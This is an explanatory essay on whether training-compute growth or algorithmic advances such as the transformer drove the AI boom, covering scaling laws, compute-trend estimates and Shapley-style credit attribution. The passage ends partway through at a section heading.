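# Compute growth or algorithms: what drove the AI boom, and what would have happened without the transformer

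## The claim and the terms needed to test it

The current boom in artificial intelligence began in 2012, when a neural network won a contest in recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin. A neural network is a program controlled by a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by running it on many examples and using a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. The arithmetic this takes is the network's training compute, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The largest training runs have used much more compute since 2012 (OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the amount doubled every 3.4 months), and many people conclude that this growth explains the boom and that better theory had little to do with it.

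The transformer is the hardest case for the view that compute growth drove the AI boom. Google researchers published this network design in 2017, and nearly all of today's language models use it. If that view is right, some other design would have worked about as well. Otherwise, the boom in language models owes a great deal to one invention.

### A strong claim and a weak one

"It was compute" can mean two things. The strong claim is that compute growth caused the boom and the methods were either already old or replaceable, so the same compute would have produced much the same systems at about the same time without any particular new idea. The weak claim is that compute and methods both contributed, but compute contributed more.

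Testing the weak claim is mostly a matter of accounting. Researchers rate a method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to match an older method. A design that matches the older method's performance with a tenth of the FLOP has a gain of 10. Training compute multiplied by that gain is effective compute. For language models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues that compute grew by a factor of ten million over roughly a decade, while better methods brought a gain of about 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, compute accounts for about three fifths of the growth in effective compute. The weak claim therefore holds on these figures, but not by a wide margin.

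The claim would also have held in several older fields. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 review in which Katja Grace looked at chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem solving. Gains from better algorithms in these fields had been 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from better hardware, and Grace warned that even this estimate was probably optimistic.

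The sum assumes that a method yields the same gain at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues argue from their own experiments that the largest gains varied with scale. If a method helps mainly in big training runs, it is not obvious how to divide the credit between compute and algorithms.

Testing the strong claim takes history as well as arithmetic, and some of the history supports it. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, writes that his laboratory in Munich published many of the basic ideas in 1990 and 1991, when few people were interested. He has a stake in being credited first, but others also trace basic ideas to earlier work. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* points out that Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues, who are often credited with backpropagation, the standard training procedure, were not the first to have the basic idea.

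Hinton's own explanation for the long wait is more mixed. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo list the four mistakes he named: the labelled data sets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers set the networks' starting parameters badly, and they used the wrong non-linearity (the simple function that each unit applies to its input). The last two are faults of method. They may have been easy to fix once noticed, as a defender of the strong claim would say, but somebody still had to notice them. *AI Generations* (2025) gives algorithms a much larger role, treating them as the limiting factor from the 1950s until the 2010s, with compute and data in supporting roles. It bases this on a history of the field's landmarks and does not measure what more compute would have done for the older methods.

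### The bitter lesson and the reply to it

The best-known argument on the compute side is a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, starts from the falling price of computation. Over the length of one research project, a researcher has roughly fixed computing power, so the obvious way to do better is to build in what people know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power turns up. Sutton then makes four observations about the past seventy years:

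1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher.
3. In the long run it reaches a plateau and even holds progress back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

His cases are chess, Go, speech and vision. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of chess. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed features.

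Sutton argues that the methods that win are general ones that keep improving as compute grows. Search and learning are themselves methods, and in his account compute won only once "a means was found to put it to good use". He could be right even if such methods are rare and hard to find, in which case the strong claim is false.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human design had moved elsewhere and that Sutton had stopped counting it. His main example is image recognition, where the successful networks are convolutional. They apply the same small pattern detector at every place in the picture because people built in the assumption that an object's identity doesn't depend on its position. Brooks thinks learning would take many orders of magnitude more computation without this assumption. People also choose the rest of the network's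 structure and the training regime, put knowledge into the labels of the training data, and design chips for particular kinds of network. Brooks also objected to the cost, since Moore's law was slowing and only very large companies could pay for the biggest runs. This objection has held up less well because those companies did pay for them.

Sutton himself concedes Brooks's main example when he writes that modern vision networks keep only convolution and certain invariances, so the two agree on many of the facts. Brooks shows that the successes needed human design, but not that new design is what changed in 2012. A defender of the strong claim can accept everything he says about convolution and still point out that convolutional networks had existed since the 1980s.

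A more recent version of the compute view has the same feature. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel about his "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, which he wrote down in 2017 and still holds. He said that clever techniques matter little and that only about seven things matter much. These are raw compute, the length of training, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, an objective that can keep scaling, and two items related to keeping the numbers stable during training. Somebody has to choose or build most of the items besides compute. The hypothesis is that a few ingredients suffice, which is a much weaker claim than that compute alone does.

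### Four phases of the boom

"The boom" covers four developments that used different methods. Image recognition came first, from 2012. Hinton's team had an error rate of 15.3 percent in that year's ImageNet contest, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up, according to the Waterloo slides. Within a few years, Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* reported that computers recognised cats, rocks and faces almost as well as people did, under certain conditions. Game playing followed from about 2015, and its most famous product was the Go program AlphaGo. Language models came from 2018. They are networks that learn to predict the next word of a text, and they can also do much else. Since 2024 developers have added reasoning models, which are language models given a second phase of training by reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and code. Amodei told Patel that performance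 in this second phase rises steadily with the logarithm of training time, much as it did in the first, though he gave no figures for Anthropic's own models.

The transformer, published in 2017, cannot have caused the advances in image recognition or the first successes in games. Both relied on convolutional networks, so a defender of the strong claim can argue that the method was old. Language models took off a year after the transformer appeared, and they used it. For them, the defender must instead argue that the method was "replaceable", the other term in the claim's definition. Old publications cannot settle that, so testing it requires experiments with the alternatives.

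Compute grew in all four phases, which is probably the most persuasive simple fact in favor of the compute explanation. But all four phases also used large collections of data and neural networks trained by backpropagation.

### Loss and scaling laws

To compare methods, researchers need a measure of how good a language model is. Give a model the words "The dogs near the gate" and it returns a probability for every word that might come next. Suppose that the next word in the text is "are", and that the model gave it a probability of one quarter. The loss on this word is the negative natural logarithm of one quarter, about 1.39. With a probability of one half it would have been 0.69. The average over a large body of text that the model did not train on is the model's loss, and lower is better. (Real models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

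A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs to describe how loss falls as compute, data or model size grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with the compute $C$ spent in the best way,

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $C_c$ is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. The 0.05 is the scaling exponent. It is a small number with large consequences: ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The formula cannot hold for ever, because text is never perfectly predictable, but it held across eight orders of magnitude. Training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 1.5 billion parameters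 that goes through 20 billion tokens needs about $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. A developer with a bigger budget could therefore work out roughly what it would buy.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that a transformer's shape had little effect on its loss, even when they varied the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40. They were comparing transformers only with each other, so this doesn't show that design is unimportant. When they trained an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same data, it did as well as the transformer on words near the start of a passage but worse on later ones.

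### One sentence, two designs

The sentence "The dogs near the gate are barking" shows the reason for that gap and for much of the interest in the transformer. To predict "are" and not "is", a model has to use "dogs", four words earlier, instead of "gate".

A recurrent network, or RNN, reads the sentence one word at a time and carries forward a memory, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. It computes the first memory from "The", the second from the first memory and "dogs", and the third from the second memory and "near". By the time it reaches "gate", its memory holds only the trace of "dogs" that survived three updates. In a plain RNN, such traces fade quickly. The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds gates, which are learned settings between closed and open. They control how much of the old memory stays, how much of the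 new word enters and how much of the result the network passes on. An LSTM can therefore retain the plural of "dogs" for a long time, but it still has to fit everything it may need later into a memory of fixed length.

The other difficulty is that the network must work through a sentence in order. Even in training, when the whole sentence is available from the start, it cannot compute its fifth memory before its fourth. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds that the backward pass, in which the training procedure traces errors back through the network, must also run in sequence, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the text. Training chips can do thousands of multiplications at once, and a long chain of dependent steps leaves much of that capacity unused. Developers can process many sentences in parallel, but the chips' memory limits how many when the sequences are long,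 as Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) explain in *Attention Is All You Need*.

Their paper introduced the transformer, which drops the running memory and relies on attention. Earlier translation systems had already used attention as an addition to an RNN. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It then multiplies the query for "gate" with the key of each word in turn, which gives one score per word. It rescales the scores and turns them into weights that add up to one, and the output for "gate" is the sum of all the values under those weights. If training has gone well, "dogs" gets a large weight at this position, and its plural arrives directly, without passing through "near" and "the". In symbols, with the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked into tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$,

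$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights.

Computing this formula for one word doesn't require the result for an earlier word, so the network can make all six predictions in the sentence ("dogs" from "The", "near" from "The dogs", and so on to "barking") at once, using a few multiplications of large tables of numbers. A mask sets the weight of every later word to zero so the network cannot copy the answer. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the network also adds to each word a list of numbers that encodes its position. For a passage of 1,024 tokens, an LSTM layer needs 1,024 sequential steps, while a transformer layer needs no more sequential steps than it did for seven words.

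The drawback is that a transformer compares every word with every word in the text, including itself. Seven words make 49 pairs, and 1,024 tokens make over a million. The advantage of processing words in parallel applies during training, but when a transformer writes new text, it too produces one word at a time, because each word depends on those before it.

In 2017 the transformer produced better translations than earlier models with less training compute. On a standard English-to-German test, the large version scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after about $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP of training. The best earlier entry in the comparison by Vaswani and colleagues, a group of convolutional networks, scored 26.36 after $7.7 \times 10^{19}$. Convolutional networks also process all positions of a sentence in parallel, so the transformer was not the only alternative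 to processing words one at a time, which is relevant to whether it was replaceable. The transformer also linked any two words directly, however far apart they were.

### What "algorithms" lumps together

Studies that compare compute with "algorithms" usually infer algorithmic progress instead of observing it directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the usual method, in which researchers take the improvement in AI capabilities, subtract the part explained by compute growth, and call the remainder algorithmic progress. Economists estimate technological progress the same way. The remainder includes everything other than compute, which here means at least four different things.

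When people say that better theory did not cause AI to take off, they usually mean mathematical theory, that is, results that let a designer predict what will work. Little theory of this kind has been central to the boom. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this to a tight feedback loop in which developers train systems directly on the measures they use to judge them, so performance can rise for years without a mature theory of why.

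Network designs found by trial and error are a separate category, and so is data. Amodei's account of OpenAI's early language models shows how much data can matter. He told Patel that GPT-1, which trained on a narrow body of literary text, generalised poorly to other kinds of text, and that broad generalisation appeared only with GPT-2, which trained on a wide scrape of the internet. Engineering, the work of making a given calculation run fast and stably on chips, is another category, though it overlaps with design. Vaswani and colleagues chose their way of scoring words partly because existing code for multiplying tables of numbers made it much faster than the main alternative.

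The transformer belongs with the designs found by trial and error. Its inventors wanted less computation per layer, more parallel work and shorter paths between distant words, and they compared the options on all three. These were sensible engineering aims, but no theorem led from them to the finished design. *Attention Is All You Need* credits one author with having tuned and evaluated "countless model variants", and it reports some of the trials. The BLEU score fell by 0.9 with one set of attention weights per layer instead of eight, and it also fell with 32 sets. Two different ways of encoding word positions did equally well. The inventors only "suspect" that their explanation for rescaling the attention scores is right. *You Could've Invented Transformers* sketches a logical route from simple word statistics to the full design, but it also says that the real discovery took a huge amount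 of trial and error and that the step to attention is not obvious.

Better methods could have caused AI to take off even if better theory did not. The transformer is the main evidence that better methods were a cause, but it is not evidence that better theory was.

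## How fast training compute grew

The phrase "doubling every few months" goes back to a 2018 OpenAI blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. *AI and compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The compute used to train a single model grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the network with which Hinton's team won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and AlphaGo Zero, a version of the Go program AlphaGo, about five years later. Larger data sets compiled since then put the long-run rate nearer to one doubling every six months.

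### How OpenAI made its estimates

For the chart at the centre of the post, headed *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, Amodei and Hernandez used two methods. Where a paper described its network fully enough, they counted operations. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one image. Each step is two FLOP, and training takes about three times as much arithmetic as merely processing the image, because of the backward pass. The network went through 1.2 million images 90 times, so the total is

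$$0.75\times10^{9} \times 2 \times 3 \times 1.2\times10^{6} \times 90 \approx 5\times10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Where the description was incomplete, Amodei and Hernandez estimated compute from the hardware. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics cards (GPUs), each capable of at most about 1.58 trillion operations a second. They assumed the cards averaged a third of that speed, because chips rarely run at their maximum. This also gives about $5\times10^{17}$ FLOP.

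The two methods don't always agree this well. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value, which is good enough when the whole range is 300,000-fold. The choice of models is a bigger worry, because the chart shows well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time. It therefore describes the largest training projects rather than the field as a whole.

OpenAI left the transformer off the chart and put it in a separate list of important results that had needed only modest compute. It estimated the transformer's training compute at about $8\times10^{18}$ FLOP, a third of the figure that Vaswani and colleagues gave for their large model, probably because OpenAI assumed that the chips ran further below their top speed. OpenAI's estimate is about 15 times AlexNet's compute but only about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's. The transformer's inventors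 therefore didn't need a record-sized run to find it, even if it later benefited from much more compute.

### The trend breaks, or seems to

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Ryan Carey (2018) called the growth "astoundingly fast" and argued that it would soon become unaffordable. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) concluded that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it. By his count, the compute of the largest run had doubled around ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Staying on the trend would have required a run costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion, with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

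Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, compiled a much larger data set of 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months (95 percent interval of 17 to 29). From 2010 on, it doubled about every 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0). They also separated out a group of unusually large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose training compute doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months. They picked this group by eye before setting a statistical threshold for it, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

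OpenAI's estimate of a 3.4-month doubling time was roughly right for the short period it covered, which happened to end on a spike in compute. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to the years from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they got 3.7 months.

AlphaGo Zero used an unusually large amount of compute for its time. OpenAI's series ends with it, which makes growth look steep, while Lyzhov's comparison roughly starts with it, which makes later growth look flat, since GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of training runs, leaves AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master out of its trend because including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower after it. Both systems used most of their compute to simulate games that generated training data. Sevilla and colleagues quote rough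 cost estimates that also show how unusual AlphaGo Zero was: about $35 million in 2017, against $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020.

Without those two programs, the training compute of record-setting models doubled every 7.5 months between 2016 and 2022, compared with every 7.2 months between 2009 and 2016, according to Sevilla and colleagues. These estimates are uncertain because they are based on only nine and seven models, respectively, but they show neither the much faster growth OpenAI reported nor the stall Lyzhov reported.

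### From 2020 to late 2026

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models (the most compute-intensive of their time) has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 percent interval is 4 to 6 times per year. Epoch AI's estimate for notable AI models of all kinds since 2010 is slightly lower, at 4.4 times per year.

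Doubling times are hard to compare by eye, since small differences compound quickly:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over five years | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 6 times | Moore's law |
| 9.9 months | 2.3 times | 67 times | Sevilla and colleagues, largest models, 2015–2022 |
| 6 months | 4 times | 1,000 times | Epoch AI, low end of the range since 2020 |
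| 5.2 months | 5 times | 3,100 times | Epoch AI, central estimate since 2020 |
| 3.4 months | 11.5 times | 200,000 times | OpenAI, 2012–2018 |

Someone who still uses the 3.4-month figure overstates five years of growth by a factor of about 65 compared with Epoch's central estimate.

As of September 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. This is a billion times the compute used to train AlexNet roughly thirteen years earlier, or just under fivefold growth a year. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates $2.1\times10^{25}$ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.

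Compute estimates for recent models are much less certain than those for older ones. Another year of fivefold growth after Grok 4 would have produced a run of about $2.5\times10^{27}$ FLOP. Such a run may have happened, but Epoch knows of no company that has disclosed one. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts one closed model of 2026 at $1.3\times10^{27}$ FLOP and identifies it as probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, but this is one author's guess.

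Many closed models have no published compute estimate. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as probably above $10^{25}$ FLOP but gives no number for any of them. For some others, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it estimates compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-v2 was more than four times too high.

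Estimates of training compute based on benchmark scores may be accurate enough for a trend line, but they're a poor basis for testing whether compute explains performance, because they already assume that better models used more compute. Using them in a study of compute and capability builds part of the result into the data.

### Cheaper chips or bigger budgets

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though people often treat it as a rule about computing power in general. In a later addendum covering 1959 to 2012, the decades before the boom, OpenAI found that training compute had also doubled about every two years, and that AI's booms and busts had hardly affected this growth. Researchers seem to have increased their use of compute about as fast as hardware improved.

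After 2012, training compute grew far faster than Moore's law. OpenAI calculated that a two-year doubling would have multiplied compute by 7 over the period in which it actually grew 300,000-fold. (The post originally used an 18-month doubling, which gives 12, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) records.) Over the thirteen years from AlexNet to Grok 4, Moore's law would have multiplied compute by about 90, but it actually grew a billion-fold.

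Most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.2-fold growth a year, which fits the measured growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of this growth and better chip performance per dollar for the rest. This split is approximate because the two rates don't cover exactly the same years and performance per dollar rises in jumps. A dollar bought almost no more performance until mid-2024, then about twice as much once a new generation of chips took over.

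Training compute has grown because runs use more chips, last longer and use faster chips. Epoch AI attributes a median of 40 to 48 percent of the growth to the number of chips, depending on how many top models it counts. AlexNet used two chips. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares the 800 GPUs used for a Google network in 2016 with the 16,384 much faster ones that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, and that most of the rest comes from faster chips. Developers also use their chips slightly more fully, which adds perhaps 7 percent, though Epoch AI had data for only 22 models and left this factor out of its split.

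Longer training runs will be the first source of compute growth to end. Training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months. Frontier models would reach that limit around 2027, and developers would then have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in compute.

This breakdown matters for Sutton's argument, which rests on the falling price of compute. Prices fall regardless of what AI researchers do, but budgets depend on their work. Companies multiplied their spending because they expected larger training runs to produce better models, so an explanation of the boom based only on compute omits why companies paid for it.

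Using more chips at once also required new methods. OpenAI noted that between 2014 and 2016 larger runs had limited value, because spreading the training data over more chips brought diminishing returns. Researchers overcame this limit partly with better hardware, such as faster connections between chips, and partly with algorithms that could use more chips, for example by processing huge batches of examples at a time. Some of the compute growth in the charts therefore depended on algorithmic work.

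### GPT-5 and the recent slowdown

Before GPT-5, OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model just before it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI has not published the figures. Continuing the old trend would have required about $10^{27}$ FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer.

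Epoch AI attributes the drop to a change in how developers could best use compute. Pre-training is the first large run on general data, and post-training is the later phase that shapes a model for tasks and reasoning. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The new reasoning methods then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch warns that the factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

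OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks this would have taken more experiments, post-training data and time than OpenAI had, at a time when Anthropic's models were ahead at coding.

GPT-5 was not an isolated case. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold growth a year would have multiplied compute by more than 50 over that period. Epoch's trend line kept rising because it follows the models with the most compute, which were not always the best ones. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals.

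Growth in final training run compute therefore does not explain much of the improvement in the best models from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI wrote in a later newsletter that capabilities had improved over the previous year "without much training compute growth".

Defenders of the compute view can fairly reply that the final training run is the wrong thing to count. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Post-training compute was also growing very fast from a small base, by one estimate tenfold every four months. Epoch expected this growth to use up the easy gains within little more than a year, after which developers would have to enlarge the whole run again. It forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

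More recent spending has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But these totals include the cost of serving customers.

Every series from AlexNet to Grok 4 counts only final training runs, so none of them shows how fast total research compute grew. Nobody has a comparable series for experiments going back to 2012. It's also unclear what should count. Epoch AI asks whether, when a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, the large model's training belongs in the smaller one's total.

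## What it means to call compute the main cause

Training compute grew enormously, but methods also improved. Because their effects multiply, it is hard to say which contributed more.

If a developer's compute grows tenfold and a better method brings a compute-equivalent gain of 10, effective compute rises from 1 unit to 100, an increase of 99. Counting the compute growth first credits it with 9 of those units, for the rise from 1 to 10, and credits the method with the other 90. Counting the method first reverses the shares.

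Logarithms get rid of this problem in simple cases. A tenfold increase is one order of magnitude, so compute and the method contribute one order each, whichever comes first. Compute's three-fifths share in language models comes from such a sum. It sets the seven orders of compute growth that Gundlach and colleagues cite against 4.3 orders for the gain of 22,000, a statistical estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*:

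$$\frac{7}{7 + 4.3} \approx 62\%$$

Ho and colleagues themselves put the growth in compute at only about a million-fold, or six orders, which lowers the share to 58 percent.

Ho and colleagues warn that the gain of 22,000 may not hold for runs of every size. They never saw a gain of even 10,000 directly in their data, and they thought some recent methods might bring little or no benefit in much smaller runs.

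### The gain as a function of compute

A more careful definition allows the gain to vary with compute. For an old method, a new method and a measure of performance such as loss, the compute-equivalent gain is the function $f(C)$ for which the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with compute $C$. For example, if the new method needs a tenth of the compute to match the old method at $10^{18}$ FLOP, then $f(10^{18}) = 10$. Gundlach and colleagues, who set out this definition, count everything except compute as part of the method, including the network's design, the training procedure and how a developer divides the compute budget between model size and data.

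If $f$ has the same value at every $C$, one number describes the gain. Epoch AI pictures this as a parallel shift to the left of the curve that plots capability against the logarithm of compute. If the gain depends on scale, the slope changes too, so the distance between the old and new curves widens as compute grows.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sort methods on this basis into compute-independent and compute-dependent. They class the transformer as compute-dependent because comparing every word with every other is a heavy overhead for a small model, while the benefit of parallel training grows with the size of the run. The label describes the scale at which a method is useful, and researchers may still discover a compute-dependent method in small experiments.

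They also trained small GPT-style models of two sizes. The methods they had classed as compute-dependent made the smaller model worse and did about as well as the baseline in the larger one. They had predicted this improvement with size, but they tested only two sizes, and the methods did not clearly beat the baseline at either.

If one method's loss stops falling at some level, no amount of compute will let it match a rival that gets below that level. In that case $f$, the number of times more compute it would need, has no finite value, and any share calculated from $f$ is undefined.

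### The part that belongs to both

Gains that depend on scale bring back the ambiguity that logarithms were meant to remove. For example, the old method might need 20 times the new one's compute to match it in a small run, and 3,360 times in a large run. These are the total gains over an LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues give for $10^{16}$ and $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, with the larger gain extrapolated from their experiments. In this example, compute still grows by seven orders of magnitude, and we measure all progress by the compute the old method would have needed.

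If only the method changes, effective compute rises 20-fold, or 1.3 orders. If only compute grows, it rises by 7 orders. Together that makes 8.3. But when both change, the new method operates at the large scale, where its gain is 3,360, or 3.5 orders, and the total is 10.5. The remaining 2.2 orders, about a fifth of the total, appear only when both causes are present. (The two scales in the experiments are really 6.1 orders apart, and with that figure the joint part is 23 percent.)

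An accountant who adds compute first gives the joint part to the method. One who adds the method first gives it to compute:

| Sequence | Orders credited to compute | Orders credited to the method | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 7.0 | 3.5 | 66% |
| Method first | 9.2 | 1.3 | 88% |
| Average of the two | 8.1 | 2.4 | 77% |

The last row is a Shapley decomposition, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint profit among partners. It takes every order in which the causes could have changed and averages how much each cause adds. Two causes have two possible orders, so each gets half of the joint part. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied the method to image recognition with three causes (compute, data and algorithms), which have six possible orders.

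They defend the averaging by arguing that it is the only rule with a certain set of attractive properties. One is symmetry, which means that causes that contribute equally get equal credit. The rule is a sensible way to divide a bill, but it is a convention. It ignores which cause came first and which would have happened anyway, and someone who wants to know why AI took off may care about both.

Shapley shares also depend on which measure of progress the researcher divides. In the example, it was orders of magnitude of effective compute. Ho and colleagues divided the fall in perplexity, a measure calculated from the loss, and attributed 60 to 95 percent of it to larger models and data sets and the rest to better algorithms. Measured in logarithms of effective compute, scaling's share in the same study is 58 percent. The choice of measure mattered much less in image recognition. When Erdil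 and Besiroglu repeated their analysis on a different scale of accuracy, the share of algorithms in the progress from AlexNet to the largest network they considered fell only from 41.6 to 40.2 percent.

In the language study, Ho and colleagues attribute 79 percent of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and an early transformer language model of 2018 to the larger number of parameters, and about 21 percent to better algorithms. These shares are little evidence about the transformer in particular, because the formula behind them assumes that methods improve at a steady rate every year. The algorithmic share therefore represents roughly two years of average progress, and would have done so whatever design had appeared in 2018.

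### Two methods with different exponents

The simplest source of a scale-dependent gain is a difference in scaling exponents. Call the part of the loss that a better model could remove the reducible loss, and suppose that it falls as $A\,C^{-a}$ for the old method and as $B\,C^{-b}$ for the new one, with $b$ larger than $a$. To find $f$, give the old method compute $C$ and let $C'$ be the compute with which the new one matches it:

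$$A\,C^{-a} = B\,(C')^{-b} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C' = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,a/b}$$

Dividing $C$ by $C'$ gives the gain:

$$f(C) = \frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-a/b}$$

If the exponents are equal, the power of $C$ is zero and the gain is constant. If $b$ is larger, the gain grows without limit as compute grows, even if nobody improves the new method further.

It is tempting to read $f(C)$ as the extra compute that the old method would need to catch up with a transformer of compute $C$. That is a different quantity. To find it, give the new method $C$ and solve for the old method's compute. The factor, written $g(C)$ here, is

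$$g(C) = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/a} C^{\,b/a-1}$$

Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for an LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer. With these values, $f$ grows as $C^{0.28}$ and $g$ as $C^{0.39}$. If compute increases a millionfold, $f$ grows about 50-fold and $g$ about 200-fold.

The two readings give very different numbers. Extended to $10^{20}$ FLOP, far above the runs in the experiment, the fitted curves imply that a transformer could match an LSTM trained with that much compute using about a ninetieth of it. An LSTM would need about 540 times the compute to match a transformer trained with $10^{20}$ FLOP. The second figure is larger because matching the transformer means reaching a lower loss, where the curves are further apart. $g$ is the right measure for asking what would have happened without the transformer, because the older method would have to match the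 transformer that developers actually trained. The accounting example above also used $g$, because it measured progress in old-method FLOP. Converting everything into transformer FLOP would give a smaller total and different shares.

The same curves cross at about $10^{13}$ FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better choice. That is well outside the range Gundlach and colleagues fitted, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the crossing shows how a design that looks unpromising in a tiny test can be far better at large scale.

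A gain can also vary with scale for reasons other than exponents. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of a bigger compute budget into a bigger model. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the amount of data should grow just as fast as the model, in work known as Chinchilla after the model they trained. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that as compute grows, the benefit of switching to the Chinchilla approach first shrinks and then increases, though it stays below tenfold for much of the range developers use today.

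Scale-dependence also makes it unclear what a "rate of algorithmic progress" measures. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers that all use the same methods, including mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each word. Only the compute changes from year to year. The models' gain over LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year, but their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2, so progress measured against ordinary transformers is zero.

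A defender of the compute explanation can fairly attribute that 63 percent to compute, since nobody invented anything during those years. A defender of the transformer can reply that the same compute would have achieved much less if developers had used it to train LSTMs. They agree on the facts but disagree about which cause should get credit for the gains that depended on both.

### Shares are not counterfactuals

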